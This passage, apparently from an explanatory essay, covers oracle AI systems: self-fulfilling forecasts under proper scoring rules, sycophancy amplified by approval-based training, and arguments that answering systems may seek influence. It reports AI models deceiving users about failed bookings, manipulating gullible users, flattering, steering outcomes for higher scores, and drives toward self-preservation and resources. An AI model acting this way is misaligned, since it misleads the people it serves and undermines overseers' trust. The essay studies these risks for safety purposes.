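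The quadratic score gives the same 0.82 to a correct forecast of 10% and a correct forecast of 90%, so it has no built-in bias towards runs. The oracle scores higher by forecasting a run because a forecast of 100% turns out wrong 5.4% of the time, compared with 8.1% for a forecast of 0%. Whether the bank suffers a run therefore depends on a few percentage points in its customers' behaviour. If the middle fixed point were at 0.4 instead of 0.6, the figures would be reversed and the oracle would calm the depositors.

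A different proper score does not help here. The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models to predict text, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Its penalty for false certainty has no limit, so the oracle would announce about 97% instead of 100%, and a run would follow about 94% of the time.

Oesterheld and colleagues invented the function f for illustration. They assume that the oracle knows f but the people who set its score do not. A system with detailed records of how millions of users respond to its answers would be well placed to estimate such a function, but nobody has shown that an existing system does so.

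### How common the problem is

The problem can arise even with a single fixed point. Perdomo and colleagues describe a forecaster who predicts the toss of a coin whose bias shifts with the forecast. With illustrative numbers in their formula, the probability of heads is 0.525 + 0.25p, where p is the forecast. Raising the forecast by ten points raises the probability by only two and a half, and the single fixed point is 70%. An honest forecast of 70% earns an expected quadratic score of 0.58. A forecast of 80% makes the true probability 72.5% and earns 0.59, the highest possible. The oracle therefore overstates the chance of heads by 7.5 points, even though people respond only weakly to its forecast.

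Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any strictly proper scoring rule can give an inaccurate forecast a higher score than an accurate one when the forecast affects the outcome. For every such rule, and every fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a reaction function that has only that fixed point and under which some inaccurate forecast scores higher. Their proof starts from a world in which any forecast fulfils itself exactly. Some forecasts score higher than others in such a world, because the expected score rises as the forecast moves toward 0, toward 1, or both. They then weaken the forecast's influence very slightly, so that only the chosen fixed point is still exactly right. The scores barely change, so a forecast that scored higher than the fixed point before still does.

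A counterexample might be rare, so they also prove a result about typical cases. They assume that f is drawn at random from a family of smooth functions, with zero probability of any particular value or slope. Then the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point. For two outcomes, the slope formula shows that a fixed point can be optimal only if its reward for influence is exactly zero, which has probability zero when f is drawn this way.

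The theorem covers only forecasts strictly between 0 and 1, so it excludes the case where announcing that a bank run is certain makes it certain. In that case, the oracle would earn a perfect score of 1 with a completely honest forecast, but it would also have destroyed the bank. A forecast at a fixed point is accurate, but the outcome it describes can be as bad as any other.

### How large the errors can be

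The same paper limits how far the best-scoring forecast can be from the truth. Let L be the largest slope of f, in either direction. For two outcomes and the quadratic score, the limit is:

|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |p − ½|

The error can therefore never exceed L/2. For the coin, where L is 0.25 and p is 0.8, the error equals its limit of L × |p − ½|, which is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. If L is less than 1, the forecast is also within L/(1 − L) × |p − ½| of the fixed point, which for the coin is 0.1. Both results assume that f has no kinks. They give some reassurance for questions on which an oracle has little influence, since it can gain little by misreporting them.

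But accuracy is a poor guide to how much the oracle has changed the outcome. Suppose the coin follows the forecast much more closely, so that the probability of heads is 0.14 + 0.8p. The honest forecast is still 70%, but the best-scoring forecast is now 100%, after which heads comes up 94% of the time. That forecast is off by only 6 points, less than before, so the oracle would look reliable to anyone who checked its record, even though it raised the probability of heads 24 points above what it would have been after the honest forecast.

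Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with the quadratic score and two outcomes, varying the slope of a linear f and the position of its fixed point. They found that for slopes up to one half, the worst cases reach the limits on error exactly. At a slope of a quarter, the largest error is 12.5 points under the quadratic score and 5.6 points under the logarithmic score.

For five outcomes, the researchers generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions and finished the calculation for 948. They measured the error as the straight-line distance between the announced and actual probabilities, so an error of 7 points in a two-outcome forecast is about 0.1. The average error was 0.100 and the median 0.076. They concluded that errors above 5 to 10% are common in this setting. The position of the fixed point predicted the error somewhat better than the strength of the oracle's influence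 did, and forecasts tended to be worse when the honest answer was far from giving all outcomes equal probability. The calculations use invented worlds and an oracle that maximises its score perfectly, so the percentages are little guide to how often a real oracle would mislead anyone.

### Changing the score

Since the size of the error depends on the scoring rule, a designer could look for a rule that makes it negligible. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecast when the event has probability p. For two outcomes, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is wrong by:

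p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p)

G′(p) is the rate at which an honest forecaster's score rises as the event becomes more likely, so it measures the gain from influence. G″(p) measures how much a small error lowers the score. A designer wants G′(p) to be tiny compared with G″(p) at every p. If G′(p) = exp(Kp), the ratio G′(p)/G″(p) is 1/K everywhere, so a large enough K makes the error as small as the designer likes. To choose K, the designer needs to know only an upper limit on the slope of f.

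The drawback is that the penalty for a small error varies enormously with the true probability. Suppose the slope is at most one half and the designer will accept an error of one percentage point. K must then be 50, and the score penalizes a small error about 4,000 times as much when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. If the designer will accept an error of at most half a point, the ratio is about 17 million. An oracle trained with such a score would learn a lot about some probabilities and almost nothing about others. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score that meets the same standard has a version of this defect.

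The exponential score also leaves the oracle able to choose between fixed points. G′(p) is positive everywhere, so among honest forecasts the oracle scores highest with the one that makes the event most likely. In the bank example, it would score higher with the forecast of 90% than with the forecast of 10%. A designer could reverse the rule to favour the lowest probability. But to do that for every question, someone would have to tell the oracle which outcomes are bad, and a pure predictor was attractive because it did not need that information.

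The repair fails when there are three or more outcomes. A two-outcome forecast can be wrong in only one dimension, and the designer can penalize errors along it heavily. A three-outcome forecast can also be wrong along a curve of forecasts that would all earn the same score if the oracle reported them honestly. The paper shows that for any proper score, there is a world in which a misreport along such a curve makes the outcome more predictable and the oracle gains by misreporting. When L is small, the smallest error that a designer can guarantee is at least proportional to L.

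In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had already shown that proper scores can reward manipulation, in a narrower model with two outcomes and occasional audits. He also constructed a simple class of scores that removes the incentive to manipulate within that model. Knowing how a prediction influences the outcome evidently helps, but designers of a general oracle would have to know this for questions that nobody has asked yet.

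### Two ways to learn from the same record

Everything above is about an oracle that compares possible announcements by the score each would earn after people reacted to it. Whether training on forecasts and outcomes produces such an oracle depends on how the training process uses the outcomes.

Suppose the newspaper covers thousands of similar banks and publishes its current model's forecast of a 100% chance of a run at each. Runs then occur at 946 of every 1,000 banks. The newspaper could use supervised learning, which treats the recorded outcomes as given and moves the forecast towards the number that would have scored best against them, in this case 94.6%. When the newspaper publishes 94.6%, runs occur at 92.6% of banks, so the next forecast is 92.6%. The forecasts keep falling until they reach 90%, where they match the frequency of runs.

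The newspaper could instead use reinforcement learning, with the score as the reward, and let the model try a range of announcements. Announcing 100% earned 0.892 on average, and 90% earned 0.82. Training therefore pushes the model towards 100% and keeps it there. The banks, depositors and scoring rule are the same in both cases.

An appendix to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* traces the difference to a single term. A supervised update takes the slope of the score with the outcome held fixed. For the quadratic score, this averages 4[f(p) − p], which is only the reward for accuracy. A policy gradient, the method Cursor used to train its Tab model, takes the slope of the expected score, including the way the forecast changes the outcome. This restores the reward for influence, f′(p)(4p − 2). A method that estimates the average score of each possible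 announcement and picks the highest also rewards influence.

Selecting among models can also bring back the missing term. Developers might train several versions of a model by supervised learning, each with different settings, and keep the one with the best total score after a period of use. No single update rewards influence, but the comparison does, because a version scores better if its forecasts make events more predictable. Developers make this kind of selection when they compare released versions on live users.

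Oesterheld and colleagues describe two other arrangements that lead to honest forecasts. One judges the forecaster by its regret, the gap between its score and the score the best rival would have earned on the same outcomes. The rival forecasts the same world that the forecaster's announcements produced, so the forecaster cannot reduce its regret by making that world more predictable. Its average regret approaches zero in the long run only if its forecasting errors do too. The other arrangement is a prediction market, in which traders buy and sell claims that pay out if an event happens. If each trader has little effect on the price, none of them gains much from steering events, and the market's forecast settles close to a fixed point.

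These two ways of learning correspond to two ideas of a good model in *Performative Prediction*. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that the first model's use produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data that its own use produces. For the coin, 70% is stable and 80% is optimal. Researchers who want low error may reasonably regard the optimum as the goal and stability as a compromise. Oesterheld and colleagues rank stability higher because, under a strictly proper score, the stable forecasts are exactly the honest ones, while the optimum is usually a forecast that the oracle does not believe.

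### Where repeated retraining settles

A forecaster that learns only from recorded outcomes may arrive at a fixed point even though it has no incentive to push towards a particular one. In the simplest version, each new model's forecast is the frequency observed after the last model's forecast, so retraining moves the forecast from p to f(p). For the coin, a model trained on tosses made when the forecast was neutral would start at 65%. Retraining would raise the forecast to 68.8%, then 69.7%, and further rounds would bring it closer to 70%.

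The bank's forecast settles at 10% if it starts below 60%, and at 90% if it starts above. If the first forecast is 50%, the next three are 47.6%, 44.6% and 41.0%, and after ten rounds the forecast is 11.6%. If the first is 70%, the forecast reaches 88% after ten rounds. A forecast of exactly 60% is accurate, but even the smallest error grows with each retraining, because the slope of f there is 1.225, which is greater than 1.

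So two newspapers with identical software and identical readers could end up with very different rates of bank failure if one started with data from a calm decade and the other with data from a financial crisis. After enough retraining, both models would have excellent forecasting records. Neither model would have chosen its outcome, but the second one's forecasts would keep nine banks in ten failing for as long as people believed them.

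Retraining may also fail to settle. If announcing p makes the probability 1 − p, a model that starts at 90% will alternate between 90% and 10% forever, although 50% would have been correct. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges quickly if the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough, and if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. They show that convergence can fail if any of these conditions is missing. They also prove that, under similar conditions, stable and optimal models lie close together. The bank doesn't meet the condition on the data because its customers respond too strongly to forecasts around 60%, so it has two stable forecasts 80 points apart.

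Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) presents these worries as a story about a prediction machine. It grew out of his interest in partial agency, in which a system optimises its output in some respects and ignores its effects in others. A more ordinary example than the bank is a man who asks a machine each afternoon what he will do that evening, and is often influenced by the answer. When it predicts a walk, he usually goes for one, because the idea appeals to him. When it predicts that he will do his accounts, he usually doesn't. The machine retrains on what he did, so it predicts walks more often, and he takes more of them. After a few months his evenings are very regular and the predictions are very accurate. The machine has only been copying his past behaviour, but retraining on his responses has selected the predictions that work best as suggestions.

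This kind of drift can be harmful even if accuracy is the only standard. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can pass every bounded statistical test of its honesty and still have the largest error of any available forecaster, when each is judged on the outcomes its own forecasts would produce. For example, if an event's probability always equals the forecast, a forecaster that announces 50% every time is perfectly honest but makes every event a coin toss. One that announced 100% every time would be equally honest and never wrong. The first forecaster's record would not show that the second was possible.

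### Who chooses between honest answers

Oesterheld and colleagues consider a forecaster that settles at a fixed point safer than one that maximises its score, because people can rely on what it announces and because the choice of fixed point depends on where training started, not on a goal. This is a real advantage, since an accidental bias towards bank runs at one newspaper need not appear at another. A score-maximising oracle would push every bank with the same customers in the same direction, and would keep doing so if conditions changed. But depositors who lose their savings in an unintended bank run are harmed just as much.

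The paper suggests using an honest oracle only for questions with a single fixed point that people would be happy with. This might work for the traffic service. But for most questions people would want to ask a superintelligence, somebody would first have to find out how the public would react to every possible answer, and the paper's own model assumes that the people in charge do not know this.

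Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that the real danger is the oracle's choice between answers, rather than its influence, which is what people consult it for. In his example, the founder of a new company asks how likely it is to succeed, and investors will also read the answer. If the oracle announces 10%, money and effort drain away and 10% becomes correct. An answer of 90% would also make itself correct, as would 80%, though only precariously. The founder's question gives the oracle no grounds for choosing among these numbers, yet the choice affects her future, and a capable system could learn to use that discretion. Heitzig would remove it by having the oracle report a set of probabilities selected by a rule fixed in advance.

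Others would design the oracle to ignore the effects of its answers. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Rubi and Johannes, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, distinguish consequence-aware oracles, which consider how a prediction will change the world when choosing it, from consequence-blind oracles, which do not. If a widely trusted consequence-aware oracle were asked about share prices, it could calculate that forecasting a rise would make people buy and forecasting a fall would make them sell. It could then choose whichever forecast made prices easier to predict. A consequence-blind oracle would treat the rest of the world as fixed and look for the one forecast that fitted it.

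Training on old data cannot distinguish an oracle that only predicts outcomes from one that chooses answers that help make themselves true. None of the outcomes in data that predates the oracle depended on its forecasts, so both kinds give the same answers and get the same scores. They diverge only after release, when people start to act on what they read. The developers would then be relying on whichever habit the model had happened to learn. A counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads, is one attempt to determine during training which habit the model learns.

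Even a consequence-blind oracle could arrive at a fixed point. It might know that a certain computer publishes influential forecasts without recognising that it is that computer. To predict share prices, it would first have to predict the computer's forecast, which depends on what the computer predicts about its own forecast, and so on. If that chain of reasoning ends, it may end at a fixed point. Rubi and Johannes consider this less worrying than an oracle that searches for the most predictable outcome, because the oracle need not have selected the fixed point to serve a goal. They consider an oracle blind to all its effects ideal for safety, but they think it is unlikely to arise by default and know of no way to structure training to make it more likely.

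## When users' approval is the reward

An oracle scored by its users' approval is rewarded for their opinion of its answer, which the answer itself helps to form, so the answer doesn't have to match what happens. An oracle scored against later events can gain by changing those events, but its forecast still has to roughly match the outcome.

Suppose a bakery owner asks an oracle whether his plan for a second shop is sound. The plan counts some of his existing customers twice, and the new shop would probably lose money. The oracle can tell him so or say that the plan is strong.

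The user can rate a reply only on what he can judge. He can tell whether it is clear, polite and detailed, and whether it agrees with him, but not easily whether its estimate of local demand is right, which is why he asked. If both replies look competent, agreement may decide the rating. He also rates the reply within a minute of reading it, while the shop would take a year to fail, so the training signal never reflects the loss.

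The reply also changes the beliefs the baker uses to judge it. If a wrong reply convinces him that his plan is sound, he will think the reply was accurate and rate it highly. He will think a correct reply is wrong if it fails to convince him. This would happen even if he disliked flattery and tried to reward the truth, because he can only compare the reply with what he believes after reading it. His ratings therefore reward replies for being convincing, and truth helps only if it makes a reply more convincing.

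### How a slight preference for flattery grows

A small bias in ratings can produce a large change in behaviour, because training compounds it. Suppose users choose a flattering reply over a correct one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the flattering reply's reward is then higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With the penalty strength β set to 1, one round of training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.20), or 1.22, if it fully optimises the objective. A model that flattered users in 20% of its replies (odds of one to four) would then do so in 23%.

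The developers then release the new model, collect new ratings and train it again. If users' preference stays at 55%, each further round multiplies the odds by 1.22.

| Rounds of training | Replies that flatter | How often users prefer the new model's reply to the original's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 23% | 50.2% |
| 5 | 41% | 51.0% |
| 10 | 65% | 52.3% |
| 20 | 93% | 53.7% |

Flattery becomes the more common reply after seven rounds. After twenty rounds, users still choose the new model's reply over the original's only 53.7% of the time, so an A/B test would show a modest improvement. A single round with β at 0.05 would have the same effect as all twenty.

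Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general result behind this arithmetic. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) If p is the share of flattering replies to a question before training, one round changes that share by:

change = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here r is a reply's reward, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the model's flattering replies, m₀ is the average over its other replies, and Z is the average over all its replies. In the example, the formula gives the 3.4-point rise in the first round.

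The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero if the model almost never flatters, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is effectively protected. But this protection weakens over many rounds. At the same 55% preference, a model that initially flattered in one reply in a thousand would flatter in 5% of replies after twenty rounds and 75% after forty.

Flattering replies can also have a lower average reward than correct ones but a higher average of exp(r/β). Suppose every correct reply earns 1, while 99% of flattering replies earn 0 and the other 1% charm users enough to earn 5. Flattering replies then earn only 0.05 on average. With β at 1, training reduces flattery from 20% of replies to 18.5%. With β at 0.5, which makes the training stronger, flattery rises to 88%, because the exponential gives far more weight to the few charming replies. A developer who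 found mild training safe could therefore be wrong to expect the same of stronger training on the same ratings.

In computational experiments with several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. They also derive a penalty that subtracts just enough reward from agreeing replies to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level. In the bakery example, the penalty would be 0.20. But their definition of sycophancy counts only agreement with false beliefs, so somebody has to know which beliefs are false. Developers can check this for arithmetic or geography, but they would struggle to do so for questions that only a superintelligence could answer.

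### Experiments with simulated users

The arithmetic depends on training finding whatever behavior earns the highest ratings, even if the starting model almost never shows it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether ordinary training does this. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models simulated the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and the researchers repeated the process with each updated model until ratings stopped rising.

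They built four settings:

- **Therapy.** Users described a temptation, such as drug use, and approved of replies that encouraged it.
- **Bookings.** The booking software returned an error that only the model could see, and users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about it.
- **Advice.** Users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. If they tried it, they enjoyed it, and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.
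- **Politics.** Users asked questions that revealed their own opinions and liked replies that shared them.

Harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use, violence and theft in the therapy setting, and it told users that failed bookings had succeeded. It left out the drawbacks of harmful actions, which made users much more likely to take those actions, and it agreed with political views however extreme.

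In those runs every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is implausible for therapy. So the researchers made only some of the therapy users manipulable, giving them backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were manipulable, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, while it advised everyone else appropriately. It still targeted manipulable users when the backgrounds did not mention gullibility. This targeting is hard to spot because, at 2%, a reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a manipulable user.

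The usual safeguards worked poorly. The researchers mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, but even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm. They did improve the model's scores on standard tests, which made it look safer than it was. Those tests, which measure sycophancy and toxic language, often didn't detect the effects of the harmful training. The model trained with 2% manipulable users scored no differently from the original.

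The researchers also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, screen the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter they tried worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the trained model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases that passed. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the trained model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to avoid mentioning the error by talking users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

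Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either. When the researchers let a trained model reason in writing before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had written.

No real person took part in these experiments, and the researchers concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, since trying something harmful always went well for the user. They found similar behaviour in models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small. They argue that the experiments are still relevant because of the 2% result. If even a few real users reward harmful replies, a model could learn in training to identify those users. That seems plausible for an oracle with millions of users whose questions reveal a lot about them, though the experiments cannot show how many such users exist or how much their ratings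 would count when combined with other rewards.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used such a mixture, including a thumbs-up reward, to train an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. It began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company had concluded something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

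The update combined the new reward with other changes, including to the model's use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory generally had this effect.

Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no release test measured it. Automated behaviour tests generally looked good. Some expert testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI relied instead on its A/B test, which counted thumbs-ups among its measures. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-ups would probably do well on that test, so the test was unlikely to reveal that thumbs-ups had become a poor guide.

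Afterwards OpenAI said it would block a release over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results were good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, planned an early trial that users could opt into, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also planned to revise its training and standing instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy, and to let users choose between several default personalities.

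The episode is the clearest public case in which approval data apparently helped make a widely used assistant worse. However, OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and did not report training the same model without the new reward for comparison. The thumbs-up data may have caused most of the decline, or it may have had a small effect that mattered only because of the other changes.

### What flattering answers do to people

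People tend to give flattering answers higher ratings, which makes thumbs-up data more damaging. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported this tendency in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first compared 11 models with people who had answered similar requests for advice, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States.

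In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which an online community had judged them in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the third experiment, they described a real conflict from their own lives to a version of GPT-4o and discussed it for eight rounds. Researchers had instructed the model either to support the participant or to disapprove. The table shows how much difference a supportive reply made.

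| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or neutral style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real dispute, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants rated the supportive replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and they were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. They also trusted it more, and many called it objective or fair. When the researchers labelled a reply as AI-written, participants rated it lower than the same reply with a human label, but it influenced them just as much. In an exploratory analysis of their letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who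 had read supportive ones.

Some of these results are weaker evidence about flattery than they first appear. The experiments had no neutral reply, and the disapproving model in the live conversations was told to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, according to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The differences therefore combine the effect of support with the effect of criticism. Nobody had established who was right in the real disputes, either, so the live experiment shows only that people prefer approval to disapproval. Only the imagined disputes, where the community had reached a verdict, come close to showing that people prefer approval to an accurate answer.

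The comparison of models has a similar weakness. In 2,000 posts where the community had blamed the writer, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. But according to the preprint, the models had to choose between two verdicts, so a coin toss would have scored about 50%. The figure could reflect poor judgement as much as sycophancy. The researchers tested the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, between March and August 2025, and newer generations have since replaced them.

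### How users rate conversations that may harm them

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use of a model rather than experiments, where participants spend a few minutes with one. Two of the four team members worked at Anthropic. The team used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with the company's Claude assistant for ones that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. They call all three disempowerment.

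Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but was much more frequent when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health. In these conversations, the assistant mostly confirmed what users already believed, including theories that somebody was persecuting them, and seldom invented falsehoods. Most of these conversations became more extreme as they went on. In others, users asked for complete messages to send to a partner and apparently sent them word for word.

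The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, for all three kinds of harm. Conversations in which a user had visibly adopted a false belief also scored above average, but those with signs that a user had already acted against their own values or judgement scored well below it. Many of the users who had acted this way expressed regret, and some said that a message they had sent didn't sound like them. These ratings fit the bakery example, in which a user punishes an error he can see and rewards one that has convinced him.

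The evidence is indirect because users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Users who give ratings may also differ from those who don't. The share of risky conversations in the rated sample rose over the year, but the researchers could not tell whether the models had changed, users had changed, or just the mix of users who chose to give ratings.

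Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, shared the users' bias. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the one the reward model scored highest. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random. The reward model was therefore roughly neutral, whereas users' raw ratings favoured disempowering conversations. That is an improvement, but it still gave the assistant no incentive to avoid disempowering replies.

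### Whose preferences should count

The ratings may be high because people often want somebody else to decide for them. If so, the ratings are less obviously wrong. Sharma and colleagues object to deference only when it distorts a person's beliefs or leads to judgements and actions that do not reflect the person's own values. But an oracle's answers may help change those values.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this difficulty in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The standard model of a decision problem uses a fixed reward function R to represent what the person wants, where R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. Carroll and colleagues replace R with a family of functions R_θ, where θ describes the person's preferences at the time. The system's actions can change θ, so the same step can be good by the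 person's old preferences and bad by the new ones.

Suppose the baker at first prefers a quiet life with one shop. Months of encouraging answers about expansion make him care much more about growth. He would score the two lives as follows.

| | By his original preferences | By his later preferences |
|---|---|---|
| One shop and a quiet life | 8 | 3 |
| A growing chain of shops | 5 | 9 |

If the oracle leaves his preferences alone, he keeps one shop and rates his life 8, but if it changes them, he builds the chain and rates his life 9. Training on the rating he gives at the time rewards the oracle for changing him, even though he would originally have rated the result 5. Carroll and colleagues show that existing training methods can create this incentive unintentionally, because they assume that preferences stay fixed. An adviser that recommends whatever maximises expected value has the same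 incentive, since it can change the person's values to suit an action that is easier to deliver instead of finding an action that suits the values they already have.

Judging every answer by the baker's original preferences would remove that reward. But it would also penalize an answer that led a smoker to stop wanting cigarettes, or taught somebody to enjoy music she used to find dull. People sometimes ask for advice because they hope to change what they want. Judging by the later preferences, on the other hand, would reward any influence that leaves people satisfied with the result. A designer could require both the earlier and the later self to approve, but that would generally leave very few answers the oracle could safely give. If the baker's two options were compared only with each other, it would rule out both the quiet life and the chain.

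Carroll and colleagues compare eight natural definitions of what it means to serve a person whose preferences change. Each definition either fails to rule out undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical, and the researchers think this trade-off probably comes with any choice of objective. A designer therefore has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. Collecting more ratings cannot settle that, because the answers have already influenced the people giving the ratings.

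The essay *static vs dynamic alignment* discusses a related choice between a system that serves what a person wanted during training and one that keeps up with what the person wants now. It favors the second but expects developers to produce the first. The second also has a drawback for an oracle with a large influence on its users, because the oracle's answers can change the wishes it is meant to follow.

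Users' regret can show that they reject what an answer led to, but they may feel none if the answer has changed what they believe. Most of the Claude users who had acted on distorted beliefs still held them when the conversation ended, and expressed no regret.

A predictor that learned from facts instead of ratings would avoid part of this problem, because whether the second shop would lose money does not depend on how much the baker values growth. But many of the questions people most want answered are about what to do, and Sharma and colleagues found the risk of disempowerment concentrated in those questions.

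### Better raters, later ratings and checks on outcomes

Developers could avoid training on users' first impressions by paying experts to rate answers, asking users to rate answers only once they know how things turned out, or measuring the outcome directly. Each would reduce the problem, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Better raters can reverse the drift, as the earlier arithmetic shows. Suppose raters notice the error in a flattering reply one time in five and reject the reply whenever they do, but otherwise still prefer it 55% of the time. They would then choose it in 44% of comparisons, and twenty rounds of training would reduce flattery from 20% of replies to 0.2%. With these numbers, raters need to catch only about one error in eleven to stop flattery from growing.

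Better raters don't help with questions whose errors no rater can detect. By the same calculation, the preference on those questions returns to 55% and flattery grows. A model that could tell which questions raters can check would learn to be accurate on those and agreeable on the rest, much as the model in the therapy experiment learned to treat 2% of users differently.

Williams and colleagues give another reason to prefer paid raters. A model usually knows nothing about the individual paid rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Anthropic's roughly neutral reward model is also encouraging. But Williams and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wen and others in which training on human ratings led models to mislead real raters about factual questions and code. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that extra ratings cannot cure sycophancy, because a choice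 between two replies discards most of what a person values and keeps the surface sign of agreement. That argument explains why more ratings of the same kind may not help, but it is less convincing for raters who can check the answer, since their choices carry different information. Bengio and colleagues object more broadly that human feedback rewards outputs for their effects on the evaluator, an objection that also applies when the evaluator is an expert.

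The baker's other problem is that he rates a forecast before he knows whether it came true. Asking for the rating later addresses this. *RLHS* (2025) proposes a version called hindsight simulation, which doesn't require waiting for the real outcome. A user, real or simulated, acts on a chatbot's advice, such as by buying a product. A model then simulates the result, including whether the product meets the user's needs, and the user rates the advice after seeing it. The chatbot can no longer get a better rating simply by making the user too optimistic. The paper applies the method to several open models that give shopping and similar advice. The protection depends on how realistic the simulated results are, and a purchase is easier to simulate realistically than a marriage or a career.

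Claude users who regretted their actions gave low ratings, which also suggests that later ratings contain information early ones lack. But a later rating can reward harm too. In the advice setting of the Williams experiment, users gave their final ratings after trying the harmful activity and enjoying it, so the model learned to encourage it. Longer delays also give answers more time to change the person who rates them. Williams and colleagues trained models on conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but they attributed this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

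Checking outcomes directly takes the rater's opinion out of the reward. It works best where a program can test the answer, as with a mathematical proof or a piece of code. Shapira and colleagues note that if a reward favours agreement in such a setting, the test must be faulty, and developers can in principle repair it. A simple check against the airline's records would have exposed the model that claimed its failed bookings had succeeded, but not the model that talked users out of travelling, because that model made no false claim to check.

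The baker's question also has the missing-outcome problem. If the oracle correctly warns him against the second shop and he listens, there will be no accounts to check the forecast against, so the best answer earns no reward.

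## How a system trained to answer could come to seek influence

An oracle's answers might lead users to ask easier questions, give it more data or pay for more computers, and any of these could raise its later scores. People have argued since at least 2008 about whether a system trained only to answer would start choosing answers to produce these effects.

### Answering as a search

Yudkowsky wrote *Dreams of Friendliness* in reply to people who thought an oracle would need no goals because it would only answer questions. He suspected they were judging by how answering feels. A woman who says "7:30" when asked the time isn't aware of pursuing a goal, but she had earlier bought a watch and, as a baby, learned to turn her head to look at things. A machine needs some equivalent of this preparation. It has to choose a strategy for each problem, gather the information it lacks, and improve its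 own code until it is intelligent enough to give superhuman answers. Yudkowsky calls these subgoals of answering because the machine would choose each one for its effect on the answers.

Easier questions would also help the oracle. One of his examples of a badly built oracle fills the universe with tiny users who ask tiny questions, which it can answer quickly and with few resources. That oracle would need some way to build things, but one limited to words could still get some of the same benefit by persuading its existing users to ask about subjects it finds easy.

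*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) similarly argues that almost all AI systems would protect their goals from modification and themselves from harm, and would try to acquire resources. It opens with a chess-playing robot, which Omohundro considers dangerous unless it is designed very carefully. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains that such a robot would develop subgoals of getting more computing power to run its algorithms and more money to buy chess books and tutors. It would also have a reason to keep itself running, because it can't play chess while it is switched off.

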